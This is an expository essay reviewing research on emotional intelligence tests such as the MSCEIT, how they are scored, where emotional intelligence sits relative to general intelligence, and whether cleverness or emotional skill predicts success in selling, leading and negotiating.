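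The two kinds of test don't seem to measure the same thing, because people who score high on one are little or no more likely to score high on the other. Brackett and Salovey report that the MSCEIT correlated 0.21 with the EQ-i and 0.18 with another self-report scale. MHS's *Appendix A*, a set of tables from the company that publishes both tests, gives correlations close to zero between most MSCEIT scores and a later version of the EQ-i. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these comparisons, in which 3,000 American and Canadian adults took a revised ability test and rated their own emotional skill. The correlation was −0.07, so people's opinions of their own emotional skill barely predict how they will do on the test.

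The questionnaires overlap much more with ordinary personality tests. Psychologists often describe personality with five broad traits, and Mayer, Salovey and Caruso collected correlations between those traits and several measures of emotional intelligence:

| Test | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCEIT (ability) | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
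| EQ-i (self-report) | −0.57 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (self-report) | −0.70 | 0.65 | 0.44 | −0.04 | 0.34 |

Neuroticism is the tendency to be anxious and easily upset. For comparison, two questionnaires designed to measure the five traits correlated 0.66 to 0.76 on the matching traits. So a high score for trait emotional intelligence mostly means that someone is calm and outgoing. This is not a problem for researchers who regard trait emotional intelligence as part of personality. But a nervous person may read faces very well, so questionnaires are a poor way to find out whether emotional *skill* belongs to general intelligence.

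The low correlations don't show that the ability test is measuring skill either. That depends on whether its right answers are right.

### Who decides the right answer?

The MSCEIT's scoring first relied on the general public. Under consensus scoring, the score for an answer is the proportion of a sample of more than 5,000 people who chose it. If 71% of them see moderate sadness in a face, anyone who gives that answer gets 0.71 of a point. The reasoning was that emotional expressions and language evolved as shared signals, so a large group should usually read them correctly. Expert scoring works the same way but uses the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotion.

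A third option is to take the answers from a theory. Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts did this in their 2008 Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, using a theory of how people's appraisals of events produce particular emotions. The risk is that the theory is wrong, or right only most of the time.

An invented question shows how much the choice can matter. In a photograph, a man at his own surprise party is smiling broadly, but the muscles around his eyes are slack. How happy is he? Suppose the public and the experts vote as below and, according to the theory, a smile of real pleasure always tightens the muscles around the eyes.

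| Answer | Public consensus | Expert consensus | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not happy | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Somewhat happy | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Very happy | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 |

A test-taker who answers "very happy" gets the top score from the public and the bottom score from the experts, while one who notices the slack muscles scores badly only with the public. But nobody has asked the man how he felt, and if he says he was somewhat happy, all three methods have given their top score to a wrong answer. Psychologists did try asking, which they called target scoring, but they gave it up because it works for only some questions and some people react in unusual ways.

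Questions about managing emotions are harder still, because the best answer depends on what a person wants. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an employee who hides their anger when the boss criticises them. This may be the best response if the employee wants to stay on good terms with the boss, but a bad one if they want to protect their self-esteem.

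In practice the public and the experts rarely disagreed as much as in the invented question. Brackett and Salovey report that people's total scores under the two methods correlated 0.91. Fiori and colleagues found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 for the branches and subscales, though on 12 of the 141 questions the two sets of scores were unrelated or opposed. This agreement is weak evidence that the experts' answers are right, because 21 people picked at random from the public would also tend to vote like the public. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) provides better evidence. It reports that experts agreed with one another more than members of the public did, especially on topics such as facial expressions, where research gives clearer answers. That is some reason to trust the experts about faces, but much less reason to trust them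 about what to do when a friend is upset.

Salovey acknowledged the difficulty in his foreword to Schulze and Roberts's handbook *Emotional Intelligence* (2004), where he asked what would follow if "the masses tend to be misguided" and who should count as an expert.

### Consistent scores and a missing branch

The MSCEIT's developers report that it gives consistent scores. When they split the test into halves, people's scores on the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.93 under consensus scoring and 0.91 under expert scoring (1 would be perfect). Reliability for the four branches ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. About 60 college students who took the test twice, three weeks apart, got similar scores both times, with a correlation of 0.86. Other researchers have reported lower figures, but Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, who earn royalties from the test, write in *The validity of the MSCEIT*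 (2012) that many of these may be underestimates. Consistent scores don't show that the answers the test rewards are correct.

The four branches proved harder to find in the scores. If the model is right, the two tasks in each branch should correlate more with each other than with the other tasks. The 2003 analysis tried models with one, two and four factors and found that four fitted best. But the researchers had set the relationship between perceiving and using equal to the relationship between understanding and managing. Langley, Contreras and Barchard (2018), in *Measuring Emotional Intelligence*, repeated the analysis with 279 undergraduates. Without that restriction, the estimated correlation between perceiving and using was 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. Earlier teams had encountered the same problem. Langley and colleagues preferred a three-factor model that combines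 perceiving and using. Rossen, Kranzler and Algina, in *Confirmatory factor analysis of the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test* (2008), also concluded that the test does not measure everything it was meant to measure, and that the using branch most needed work.

This doesn't prove that people have no separate ability to use emotions in thinking, because analysts need at least three tasks to identify a factor properly, and the MSCEIT has only two for each of its four branches. But for most of this period, the branch for using emotions had little support beyond the theory that proposed it.

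### Is the whole idea invalid?

In 2005 Edwin Locke, an organisational psychologist, argued that emotional intelligence is an invalid concept. He complained that its supporters define it in too many ways, and he described Goleman's version as "preposterously all-encompassing". He denied that people can reason with emotions, and he suspected a political motive, the wish for everyone to be intelligent in some way.

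Ashkanasy and Daus answered Locke in the same journal. They largely agreed with him about Goleman, but said he had failed to distinguish Goleman's version from the four-branch model. This seems a fair reply, since a concept doesn't become invalid because a bestseller stretches it. They also rejected the charge about politics, which would not affect the evidence even if it were true.

Their reply about reasoning is weaker. They cite one of Antonio Damasio's patients, whose brain injury had damaged his emotional life but left him with a high IQ. He could drive safely on icy roads but couldn't choose a date for his next appointment. The case suggests that people need feelings to make decisions. It doesn't show that healthy people differ in their *ability* to reason with feelings. The branch meant to capture that ability, using emotions, is the one that factor analysts could not find.

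### Conformity or knowledge instead of skill

Even if the concept is sound, consensus scoring may reward people for seeing emotions the way everyone else does. A person who notices a forced smile that most people miss will lose marks. Ashkanasy and Daus reply that someone who calls a face angry when the public or the experts call it happy is surely wrong. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso add that parts of Wechsler's IQ tests use a somewhat similar method.

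These replies work for easy questions. But a good intelligence test also needs questions that most people get wrong, and consensus scoring can't have any because it counts the most common answer as right. Fiori and colleagues found signs of this problem even with expert scoring, in the answers of 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. The questions were too easy to distinguish between high scorers. For most questions, the people with the highest estimated ability were not the most likely to choose the experts' best answer.

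They also found that on 43 of the 50 perceiving questions, the most common answer was that the emotion was not present at all. This is partly to be expected, since a sad face should get a low rating for happiness. But people who habitually choose the low end of a scale can then gain points without looking very closely.

Another objection is that the tests measure what people know about emotion, not what they can do with it. Ashkanasy and Daus report their colleague Claire Ashton-James's view that a true test would put people in situations where they feel the emotions in question. Langley and colleagues note the related criticism that no MSCEIT task requires people to identify or express their own emotions.

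Comparisons with other tests give the objection some support. Roberts, Schulze and colleagues (2006) gave 138 people the MSCEIT, two other measures of emotional skill and four intelligence tests. The two other emotion measures loaded on the same factor as the intelligence tests, not with the MSCEIT. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso concede that most published correlations between the MSCEIT and other tests of perceiving emotion fall between 0 and 0.30, which is low for tests that supposedly measure the same ability.

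The test's defenders point to results outside the test. People with higher scores were better at predicting how they would feel after an event such as a presidential election. In another study, classmates or colleagues were somewhat more likely to name high scorers as sensitive to others, with a correlation of 0.29. These results suggest that the scores reflect something real about how people deal with emotion, but knowledge alone could explain a good part of the results. In the handbook's foreword, Salovey himself wanted future tests to assess people in "ongoing, fluid situations" as well as their stored knowledge.

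This objection applies most strongly to the managing branch. EVR, the accountant with the frontal injury, did well on tests of social knowledge while his own life fell apart. A language model can learn a great deal about feelings from text, so it might likewise choose good answers without being able to comfort anyone.

### What MSCEIT 2 changed

The revised test of 2025, the MSCEIT 2, replaces vote counting with what Mayer and colleagues call *veridical* scoring, meaning that the answers should be true and not merely popular. They based the questions on published research and recruited eight psychologists who had published in the area. For each branch, these experts received a manual of 12 to 22 pages summarising the relevant studies. The experts gave each possible answer two points or zero, with one point available on some questions. Then they discussed their disagreements and threw out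 questions that had no clear answer.

For the question about the man at the surprise party, such a panel could give full marks to "not happy" even though only 10% of the public chose it. It could also decide that a photograph can't settle the answer and drop the question. So the new method can, in principle, include hard questions.

The revision also replaced most of the rating scales with multiple choice or ranking, which makes it harder to gain points from a habit of choosing low numbers. It has 83 scored questions, and the using branch is now "Connecting Emotions", the ability to relate emotions to things like bodily sensations and images. That branch's reliability is only 0.56, against 0.88 for the whole test. When 221 people took both versions, their overall scores correlated 0.69 after statistical corrections. The understanding branch barely changed, with a correlation of 0.93, but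 the old using branch and the new connecting branch correlated only 0.29, so they probably don't measure the same thing.

Experts still decide which answers are correct, and the eight experts may agree partly because they have read the same manuals. Discarding disputed questions makes the remaining answers easier to defend, but it may also remove the ambiguous situations in which emotional skill is most useful. The test is also still least precise for the highest scorers. A score of 130 has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with about 9 for a score of 85.

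## 2010 to 2025: Where emotional intelligence sits among mental abilities

Since 2010, psychologists have given the same people tests of emotional skill and ordinary intelligence tests. The results mostly show that scores on the emotional tests partly reflect general intelligence (g) but also have something in common that g does not explain. How strongly they reflect g is less certain, and it seems to differ for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions.

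### Twenty-one measures and four models

*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) is the most thorough attempt to place emotional intelligence among other abilities. It used 21 measures from 688 college and community college students. Fifteen covered broad abilities already in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, with three each for fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval (how readily people call things to mind). The other six were MSCEIT tasks, two each for perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. The study did not include the branch for using emotions, which earlier factor analysts had struggled to find.

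MacCann and colleagues then compared several kinds of model:

- **One factor.** All 21 measures reflect g, and nothing else connects them.
- **Correlated factors.** There are eight abilities, five traditional and three emotional. Any two may correlate, and the model doesn't try to explain why.
- **Hierarchical.** Perceiving, understanding and managing load on a factor for emotional intelligence. That factor loads on g, next to fluid reasoning and the other broad abilities.
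- **Bifactor.** Each measure loads directly on g and also on one narrower factor that is unrelated to g.

Each model implies a value for each of the 210 correlations among the 21 measures, and it fits well if those values are close to the observed ones. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the measures are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 and prefer 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining error, adjusted for the model's complexity. Lower is better, and 0.08 is a common upper limit.

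Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, give the figures for three of the models:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.977 | 0.062 |
| Eight correlated factors | 0.976 | 0.064 |
| Bifactor | 0.973 | 0.072 |

MacCann and colleagues judged the hierarchical and correlated-factor models adequate. The differences in the table are far too small to show which of the three models is true. The better argument for the hierarchical model is its simplicity. It closely reproduces the 28 correlations among the eight factors from only nine loadings: three for the emotional branches on emotional intelligence, and six for the broad abilities on g.

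In that model, emotional intelligence loaded 0.80 on g. Squaring that gives 64%, so g accounted for nearly two thirds of the differences in emotional intelligence among students, and the rest was separate from g. MacCann and colleagues proposed adding emotional intelligence to the middle layer of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, alongside abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing.

### How the hierarchical and bifactor models differ

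In a hierarchical model, g can affect an emotional test only by way of emotional intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that emotional intelligence loads 0.7 on g. The part of it unrelated to g then has a weight of √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71. Suppose also that a test of understanding emotions loads 0.8 on emotional intelligence and a test of perceiving them loads 0.5. (The branches are left out to keep the sums short.) Then:

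understanding score = 0.56 × g + 0.57 × the separate emotional part + a remainder

perceiving score = 0.35 × g + 0.36 × the separate emotional part + a different remainder

The understanding test has higher weights, but g and the separate emotional part count about equally in both tests. The hierarchical model requires their ratio to be the same for every test of emotional intelligence.

A bifactor model lets the balance between g and the emotional factor differ from test to test. It could give the understanding test a weight of 0.7 on g and 0.2 on the emotional factor, and the perceiving test 0.2 on g and 0.5 on the emotional factor. This flexibility is useful if some emotional tests mostly measure general reasoning and others mostly measure something else. But it also lets the model match more patterns of data, so a good fit is weaker evidence for the model. Simonet and colleagues cite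 a comparison across many intelligence test batteries in which bifactor models fitted better than hierarchical ones 90% of the time. Some of that advantage is expected because the hierarchical model is a special case of the bifactor model.

### A replication with other tests

The 2014 result might have depended on peculiarities of the MSCEIT, so *A conceptual replication of emotional intelligence as a second-stratum factor of intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) replaced every measure and tested 830 people online. In the test of perceiving emotions, people looked at ten photographs of eyes and chose the word that described each expression. In the tests of understanding and managing emotions, they read short descriptions of situations and picked the most likely emotion (understanding) or the most effective response (managing). Letter and number series measured fluid reasoning,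 and 16 verbal reasoning questions served as a proxy for acquired knowledge.

All the scores correlated positively. The emotional tests correlated 0.50 with one another on average, and 0.38 with the other two tests.

That difference suggests an emotional factor, but comparing two models tests this more directly. In one model, the three emotional abilities loaded straight on g, as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge did, and the CFI was 0.903. In the other, they loaded on emotional intelligence, which in turn loaded on g, and the CFI rose to 0.939. A model with g as its only factor had a CFI of just 0.813. So the emotional abilities shared something that g did not explain.

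Emotional intelligence loaded 0.70 on g in this sample, close to the 0.74 for fluid reasoning. But g was rather narrow. The first estimates for acquired knowledge were mathematically impossible, so Evans and colleagues removed any part of acquired knowledge that was separate from g. This made g identical to whatever the verbal reasoning questions had in common. The loading might well have been different with a wider range of intelligence tests, and they acknowledge that their coverage of intelligence was limited.

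*Working memory updating of emotional stimuli predicts emotional intelligence in females* adds a third estimate, from another emotional test. In its sample of women, there was a relationship of 0.57 between the factors for emotional intelligence and IQ. The three estimates therefore range from just under 0.6 to 0.8. Emotional intelligence and IQ were strongly related in these samples, but not identical in any of them.

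### What a loading of 0.7 means for one person

Put g and emotional intelligence on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a loading of 0.7:

emotional intelligence = 0.7 × g + a remainder

The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.49), or about 0.7. Someone two standard deviations above average on g (an IQ of 130) has an expected emotional intelligence 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average, or 121 on the IQ scale.

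People with that level of g will vary around 1.4. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds will fall between 0.7 and 2.1. About one in five will be at least as far above average in emotional intelligence as they are in g, and about one in 40 will be below average.

This calculation applies to the factors, which in theory have no measurement error. Real test scores are less closely related. Simonet and colleagues found that total scores on a newer emotional test correlated 0.35 with scores on a short reasoning test. If all we know is that someone scored two standard deviations above average on the reasoning test, their expected score on the emotional test is only 0.7 standard deviations above average, and they have nearly a one in four chance of scoring below average on it.

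In the results from Evans and colleagues, a typical emotional branch loaded 0.88 on emotional intelligence, which loaded 0.70 on g, and fluid reasoning loaded 0.74 on g. Multiplying the three gives an expected correlation of about 0.46 between that branch and fluid reasoning. Measurement error lowers it further, and the observed correlations between the emotional tests and the reasoning test averaged 0.32. People who quote a loading of 0.8 and people who quote a correlation of 0.3 may therefore be describing much the same data. Both numbers describe differences among people, so whether the same abilities go together in a machine is a separate question.

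### Managing one's own feelings may be an exception

The newer test that Simonet and colleagues used, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, describes situations at work. To measure perceiving, it shows 42 short video clips in which actors speak a meaningless sentence while expressing one of 14 emotions, and people name the emotion. It also separates managing other people's emotions from regulating one's own, which the MSCEIT combines in one branch.

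Simonet and colleagues analysed the scores of 821 American undergraduates on this test and on nine puzzles in which people work out the missing piece of an abstract pattern. A model with a single factor fitted very badly, but models with correlated factors, with g at the top, or with a bifactor structure all fitted well. Perceiving, understanding and managing others' emotions each correlated with fluid reasoning at an estimated 0.42 to 0.55. In the bifactor model, their average loadings on the general factor were 0.38 or 0.39, slightly higher than the 0.36 for the puzzles.

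Regulating one's own emotions, in contrast, correlated −0.03 with the puzzles and had an average loading of only 0.04 on the general factor. Simonet and colleagues suggest that it may be a distinct ability, like the self-understanding that Howard Gardner included among his intelligences, or that it may not be an ability at all. The questions describe an upsetting situation and ask people what they *would* do or think. An anxious student may know that brooding makes things worse and still answer, honestly, that they would brood. Scores correlated −0.30 with neuroticism, which fits this explanation.

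The MSCEIT's managing questions test whether people know what would work, and scores on them do correlate with intelligence. So knowing how to handle a feeling may be part of g while actually handling it is not. Simonet and colleagues suggest testing this by asking people for the best response instead of their own likely response and seeing whether the scores start to correlate with reasoning.

### Why understanding emotions is closer to g than perceiving them

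Simonet and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Sally Olderbak and colleagues, which combined 352 correlations from more than 15,000 people. It gives the average relationship of each branch with fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge taken together:

| Branch | Correlation with fluid and acquired ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 0.43 |
| Perceiving emotions | 0.20 |
| Managing emotions | 0.20 |
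| Using emotions | 0.19 |

Understanding stands out, most likely because its questions are quite close to vocabulary questions combined with reasoning puzzles. To work out that frustration is the feeling most likely to turn into anger, people need to know fine differences between words and apply a rule about how feelings develop. Recognising fear in a face takes much less deliberate reasoning. It depends more on noticing visual details quickly, and most people have practised it since infancy.

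The format of the questions may also affect how strongly each branch correlates with intelligence. Mayer and colleagues note that understanding was the only branch of the original MSCEIT to use multiple choice, the usual format of intelligence tests. The other branches asked for ratings, and differences in how people use rating scales add noise, which would weaken the correlations.

The Geneva test is a useful check because its perceiving questions ask people to pick an answer. On that test, perceiving was about as closely related to fluid reasoning as understanding was, which suggests that some of the gap in the meta-analysis comes from the MSCEIT. The MSCEIT probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the average correlation between intelligence and recognising emotions from nonverbal cues is only 0.19 across 133 samples that used a variety of tests.

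The revised MSCEIT gives another reason to treat perceiving separately. In the sample of 3,000 adults, Mayer and colleagues found that a one-factor model did not fit but a four-factor model did, with a CFI of 0.934 before they shortened the test. Understanding, managing and connecting emotions (the replacement for the using branch) had estimated correlations of 0.77 to 0.91 with one another, while perceiving correlated only 0.52 to 0.57 with the other three. Mayer and colleagues put the average correlation between different broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, at about 0.60, and they wanted the parts of emotional intelligence to correlate at least that strongly. By that standard, perceiving might be a separate broad ability. They want more evidence from other tests before drawing that conclusion, which seems right, since tests that use pictures and videos may also measure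 visual skills unrelated to emotion.

This study is evidence about the internal structure of emotional intelligence. It can't show how close any of the four branches is to g, because the reported analyses include no ordinary intelligence tests. *Models of Cognitive Ability and Emotion Can Better Inform Contemporary Emotional Intelligence* (2016) says it is clear that emotional tests form a group among mental abilities, but less clear how that group divides up. That still seems fair.

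### Skills with people and skills with things

Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, tested whether skills with people form a group of their own, as Edward Thorndike expected. They used 2,322 correlations from 87 studies published between 1930 and 2020, and sorted the tests into three groups. People-centred tests covered emotional intelligence, social intelligence and personal intelligence, which is the ability to reason about personality. Thing-centred tests covered numbers, shapes and abstract patterns. Mixed tests, such as vocabulary and reading, involve both people and things.

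After a correction for measurement error, the average correlations were:

| | People-centred | Mixed | Thing-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-centred | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Mixed | | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Thing-centred | | | 0.74 |

Thorndike was right that people-centred tests correlate most with one another and least with tests about things, but the differences are modest. People-centred tests also correlate with one another much less strongly than thing-centred tests do. For example, someone who is good with numbers is very likely to be good with shapes, while someone who reads faces well is only somewhat likely to understand personality.

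Some of that looseness may come from the tests. Social intelligence tests had an average reliability of 0.63, and one was as low as 0.10. Corrections for measurement error can't be trusted when reliability is that low, as Spearman's correlation of 1.01 showed. Bryan and Mayer also classified fluid reasoning as thing-centred because the usual tests of it involve abstract patterns. But people presumably reason about one another too, so the two kinds of thinking behind the 0.29 have something in common. Finally, 58 of the 87 studies included university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population does. A narrower range usually makes correlations smaller, so the correlations in the general population may be somewhat higher.

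### Is it only reading ability?

Nearly all these emotional tests use words, even when the question is about a face. A person who doesn't know what "contempt" means will struggle to choose it as an answer. Navarro and colleagues concluded that shared language ability explains much of the link between g and theory of mind, and it might also explain much of the link between g and scores on these emotional tests. In the replication by Evans and colleagues, each emotional test correlated more with the verbal questions than with the letter and number series. In the study of women, the emotional test correlated 0.53 with a test of acquired knowledge and only 0.28 with a test of fluid reasoning.

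In the Geneva results, though, three of the four emotional abilities had estimated correlations of 0.42 or more with abstract pattern puzzles, which contain no words. Those correlations should be absent if language explained the whole relationship. Olderbak and colleagues also found that each branch was about as strongly related to fluid reasoning as to acquired knowledge. So verbal skill probably inflates the link between emotional intelligence and g in some studies without creating it.

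Emotional tests that barely use language would help, such as matching a voice to a face that expresses the same feeling. If scores on such tests still loaded 0.7 on g, reading ability would no longer be a serious explanation for the loading.

### How independent are the tests?

*Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place* notes that research on ability emotional intelligence has relied mostly on the MSCEIT and its predecessor. This makes it hard to tell whether a finding reflects emotional skill or the test itself. The replication by Evans and colleagues and the Geneva study reduce this concern, because neither used the MSCEIT and both found that emotional abilities overlap with general ability but are not identical to it.

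The replication is not completely independent of the 2014 study, however. Its tests of understanding and managing emotions are short versions of tests by Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts, who both co-wrote the 2014 paper. The tests also share the general approach of giving credit for answers that match a theory or a panel of experts. If clever people are better at guessing what psychologists consider the right answer, every test of this kind will load on g.

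That explanation works less well for perceiving, because it is hard to guess how an expert would interpret an actor's tone of voice without hearing the emotion in it. The Geneva test's perceiving scores are therefore some of the better evidence that the overlap with g involves skill and not just familiarity with what psychologists recommend.

### Several models fit

Factor analysis is better at ruling models out than at proving one. A model with a single general factor failed in the replication, on the Geneva test and on the revised MSCEIT, which is good evidence that emotional tests measure more than g. But the correlated-factor and hierarchical models fitted almost equally well in the 2014 study, and in the replication both had a CFI of 0.939. Evans and colleagues chose the hierarchical model partly because it agrees with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. That is a reasonable choice, but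 it means the result isn't strong independent support for Cattell-Horn-Carroll.

How well a model fits also depends on the fit index and the sample. In the replication, the one-factor model had a poor CFI, but its RMSEA of 0.028 would have passed easily on its own. Mayer and colleagues found a one-factor model almost acceptable in a pilot study of the revised MSCEIT with 523 people, then rejected it in the sample of 3,000. Evans and colleagues could not get any bifactor model to produce a solution, while a bifactor model fitted the Geneva test very well. These inconsistencies don't change the broad conclusion, but they are a reason not to trust the exact position of emotional intelligence in a diagram.

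Even a hierarchical model that fit the data perfectly would not show that g *causes* emotional skill, because mutualism and process overlap theory also predict positive correlations.

### From test scores to life

The objection that emotional tests mostly measure knowledge also affects how to read these loadings. Fiori and Vesely-Maillefer distinguish a crystallised component of emotional intelligence (knowledge about emotions) from a fluid component (processing emotional information). If the tests mainly measure the crystallised component, the loadings of 0.7 and 0.8 mostly describe how g relates to knowledge about emotions, and g could be less strongly related to emotional skill in real situations.

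There is some evidence that these test scores predict performance in college. Simonet and colleagues compared students' scores with their cumulative grades at the end of college, on average almost two years later. Skill at perceiving emotions predicted grades even after the analysis accounted for fluid reasoning, and about as well as fluid reasoning did. Bryan and Mayer describe earlier studies in which, after accounting for other abilities, personal intelligence predicted performance in college courses about people but not in science and mathematics courses. They also warn that a second test can improve predictions just by making up for measurement error in the first.

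Regulating one's own emotions, the skill unrelated to g, was the only emotional ability on the Geneva test that predicted every measure of well-being and engagement with college. But when Simonet and colleagues controlled for personality, it no longer predicted how often students felt good or bad to a statistically significant degree. All of these outcomes were grades or questionnaire answers. The researchers did not observe students comforting a friend, settling a quarrel or persuading anyone.

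## 1998 to 2025: Are clever or emotionally skilled people better at influencing others?

Emotional intelligence loads about 0.7 on general intelligence (g), but that would matter little for manipulation if neither made people better at influencing others. The best places to check are jobs that mostly involve influencing people, such as selling, leading and negotiating.

### High ratings and ordinary sales

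Salespeople persuade others for a living, and their employers count the results. Vinchur and colleagues (1998), in *A Metaanalytic Review of Predictors of Job-Performance for Salespeople*, combined studies that measured success by supervisors' ratings or by actual sales. Some of the correlations were:

| | Supervisors' ratings | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
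| Achievement (part of conscientiousness) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Potency (part of extraversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |

So supervisors thought well of clever salespeople, even though they sold hardly any more than their colleagues. The correlation of 0.04 between cleverness and sales accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in sales, while the correlation of 0.41 for achievement accounts for about 17%.

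Business Psychology, a site that summarises research for employers, suggests that clever and older salespeople may mentor younger ones, which would raise the younger ones' sales but leave the mentors less time to sell. Another possibility is that clever salespeople are good at impressing the boss. That would still be influence, but over someone who sees them every week and probably values intelligence.

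Sales figures also depend on factors such as the product and the territory, which weakens every correlation with sales. But this can't fully explain the low correlation for general ability, because the drive to achieve still correlated with sales at 0.41. Going by these figures, a drive to achieve matters far more to selling than general ability does.

### Leaders who are too clever for their followers

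Intelligence predicts leadership better than it predicts sales, but still not very well. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. If both follow a bell curve, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence would be above-average leaders, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

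The correlation was stronger when studies measured a leader's intelligence by other people's impressions instead of written tests. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why you might be more intelligent than your boss* (2015), people may think leaders are clever because they know the leaders have power. If so, status produces some of the apparent link between intelligence and influence. Judge gave more weight to personality. In the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004), he describes Bill Clinton and Ronald Reagan as very different leaders who were both charismatic, partly because both were extroverts.

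Past a certain point, more intelligence may even make a leader look worse. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. The theory assumes that people can follow someone up to about one standard deviation cleverer than themselves, and that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. A leader's influence then depends on the difference between the share of the group who are less clever but can still follow and the share who are cleverer:

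| Leader's intelligence, relative to the group | Less clever but can follow | Cleverer than the leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34.1% | 50.0% | −15.9 |
| 1.2 standard deviations above | 30.6% | 11.5% | 19.1 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 13.6% | 2.3% | 11.3 |

The difference is greatest at about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues estimated that their managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they predicted a peak at an IQ of about 124.

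They studied 379 mid-level managers, 171 of whom took a 12-minute intelligence test. On average, nearly eight subordinates, peers and bosses rated each manager anonymously. Ratings for most kinds of good leadership rose with IQ, peaked at about 120 and then fell. By 128 the slope was clearly negative. But if the scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 managers scored above 128, so I trust the rise more than the fall.

 

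What counts as good leadership also depends on who is judging. Antonakis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the brightest American presidents performed better overall but entered office with the narrowest margins of victory. They quote a psychologist's cynical remark from 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". A leader's popularity is more relevant to manipulation than how well they govern.

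The theory also assumes that clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because some listeners would find it condescending and others unsophisticated. A leader who could simplify without putting anyone off would avoid the penalty, so more intelligence would always help, though each extra point would help less than the last. The peak at 120 may therefore result more from how clever people usually talk to groups than from a limit on how useful intelligence can be.

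### Restricted range

Managers, like university students, are a selected group who probably differ less in intelligence than the general population does, so correlations among them may look too small. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = r × u ÷ √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the sample, and u is the standard deviation in the general population divided by the one in the sample. For the managers in the 2017 study, u was about 1.17, which would raise a correlation of 0.21 to 0.24. Judge, Colbert and Ilies made a somewhat larger correction and got 0.27. But even if salespeople varied only half as much in intelligence as the general population (u = 2), a correlation of 0.04 with sales would rise only to 0.08.

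Psychologists disagree about how much to correct. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, published by SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes a 2022 reanalysis in which Paul Sackett and colleagues challenged the corrections behind decades of research. They found that structured interviews may predict job performance better than cognitive ability does. In *A Contemporary Look* (2024), Sackett, Demeke and colleagues add that the best-known data on ability and job performance are more than 50 years old.

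Selection can also create a pattern that doesn't exist in the wider population. Suppose a company promotes people who are very clever or very charming. Few of its managers will lack both, so the cleverest managers will tend to be less charming than the rest, even if cleverness and charm are unrelated in the general population. This could explain some of the fall in leadership ratings above an IQ of 120.

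### Reading emotions across the negotiating table

A negotiator's emotional skill can help the other side. In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) had 65 pairs of people, mostly students, negotiate a job contract. One person in each pair played the recruiter and the other the employee, and they had 30 minutes to agree on eight issues, such as salary and vacation days. Each earned points for the terms they got, and the researchers converted the points into money.

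On two issues, one person's gain was the other's loss. On two others, both wanted the same thing, although neither could see the other's points. The remaining four issues mattered more to one person than to the other, so both could do better by conceding the issues they cared about less. The pair's total points measured how well they found such trades, and each person's own points measured how much of the total they got.

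General mental ability was unrelated to the results, but the sample was too small to detect weak effects reliably, and four earlier studies had found that cleverer pairs did slightly better together. People who were good at recognising emotions in short video clips belonged to pairs that earned more in total. Their *counterparts* earned more individually and found them more cooperative and likable.

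This is some evidence against the idea that people who read emotions well use the skill to exploit others. But the negotiators met only once, earned an average bonus of 19 Swiss francs, and had little reason to be ruthless.

*On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* (Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein, 2013) combined a wider set of negotiation studies. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted at least some outcomes, and the effects were stronger in the field than in the laboratory. Those outcomes included how satisfied the other side felt, so the finding doesn't mean that clever or emotionally skilled people always get more for themselves.

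Whether emotional intelligence helps leaders is even less settled. Slides from the publisher McGraw Hill describe a 2009 debate in which both sides agreed there had been no good research on the question. When researchers debated it again in 2022, they still had problems defining and measuring emotional intelligence.

### Quick thinking and charisma

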